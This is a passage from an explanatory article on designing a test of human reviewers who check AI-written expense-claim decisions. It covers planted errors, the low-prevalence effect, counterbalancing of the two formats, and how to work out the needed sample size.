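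**The planted errors should be realistic and of both kinds.** The mistakes found in the accuracy run are the best material, because the result depends strongly on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most AI systems found more of the blatant planted errors than of the subtle ones. Each planted mistake should also exist in both formats, which isn't always possible. Lim and colleagues inserted errors into their factual questions in only two of the six layouts, the ones that allowed a clean edit. In the expense claims, the planted mistake should be in the decision, such as overlooking the hospitality rule, so that the prose and the form can each show as much of it as they normally would.

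**Each reviewer should see both formats.** Half should start with prose and half with the schema, so that practice and fatigue don't favour either. No reviewer should see the same claim twice, but each claim should appear in both formats across the group. The test should include correct claims so that the company can count false alarms. The company should also record how long each review takes and tell reviewers that a model wrote the answers. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

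The share of claims with planted errors should also be close to the real error rate, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that people searching for rare targets become much more reluctant to report one, while their ability to tell targets from distractors hardly changes. These were visual searches, but a similar effect seems likely when people read claims.

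Planting errors to measure reviewers' performance can also change that performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for two rare letters and added trials with known targets. When all the added targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A company that planted only listed errors could train its reviewers to find those errors and then overestimate how well the form works.

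### How many planted errors a test needs

Telling a detection rate of 50% from the break-even rate of 64% takes about 195 planted errors per format:

```
n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

p = 0.50, q = 0.64, m = their average, 0.57
```

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. The formula treats every judgment as independent, but one reviewer's judgments are related because a careless reviewer will miss many errors. If each reviewer sees ten planted errors per format and the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.1, the required number rises to about 370. Giving every reviewer both formats offsets part of this increase, because a careful reviewer is likely to be careful with either.

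If 10% of the test claims are wrong, 195 planted errors require 1,950 claims per format, or about 33 hours of reading at a minute each. The company could spread the planted errors over several months of normal work, as airports do, as long as its software stops those claims from being paid.

A test that counts the two kinds of error separately can be much smaller if the differences are large. With the rates assumed earlier, telling 90% from 50% would take about 20 listed errors per format, and telling 20% from 50% would take about 40 unlisted ones. The company could then weight the two rates by how often its model makes each kind of error.

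A team would have to repeat the accuracy run whenever the model changes. If a new model made 50 listed errors instead of 100 but still made 40 unlisted ones, and reviewers caught the same share of each kind as before, the overall detection rate would fall from 70% to 59%. Reviewers would still miss fewer errors, 37 instead of 42.
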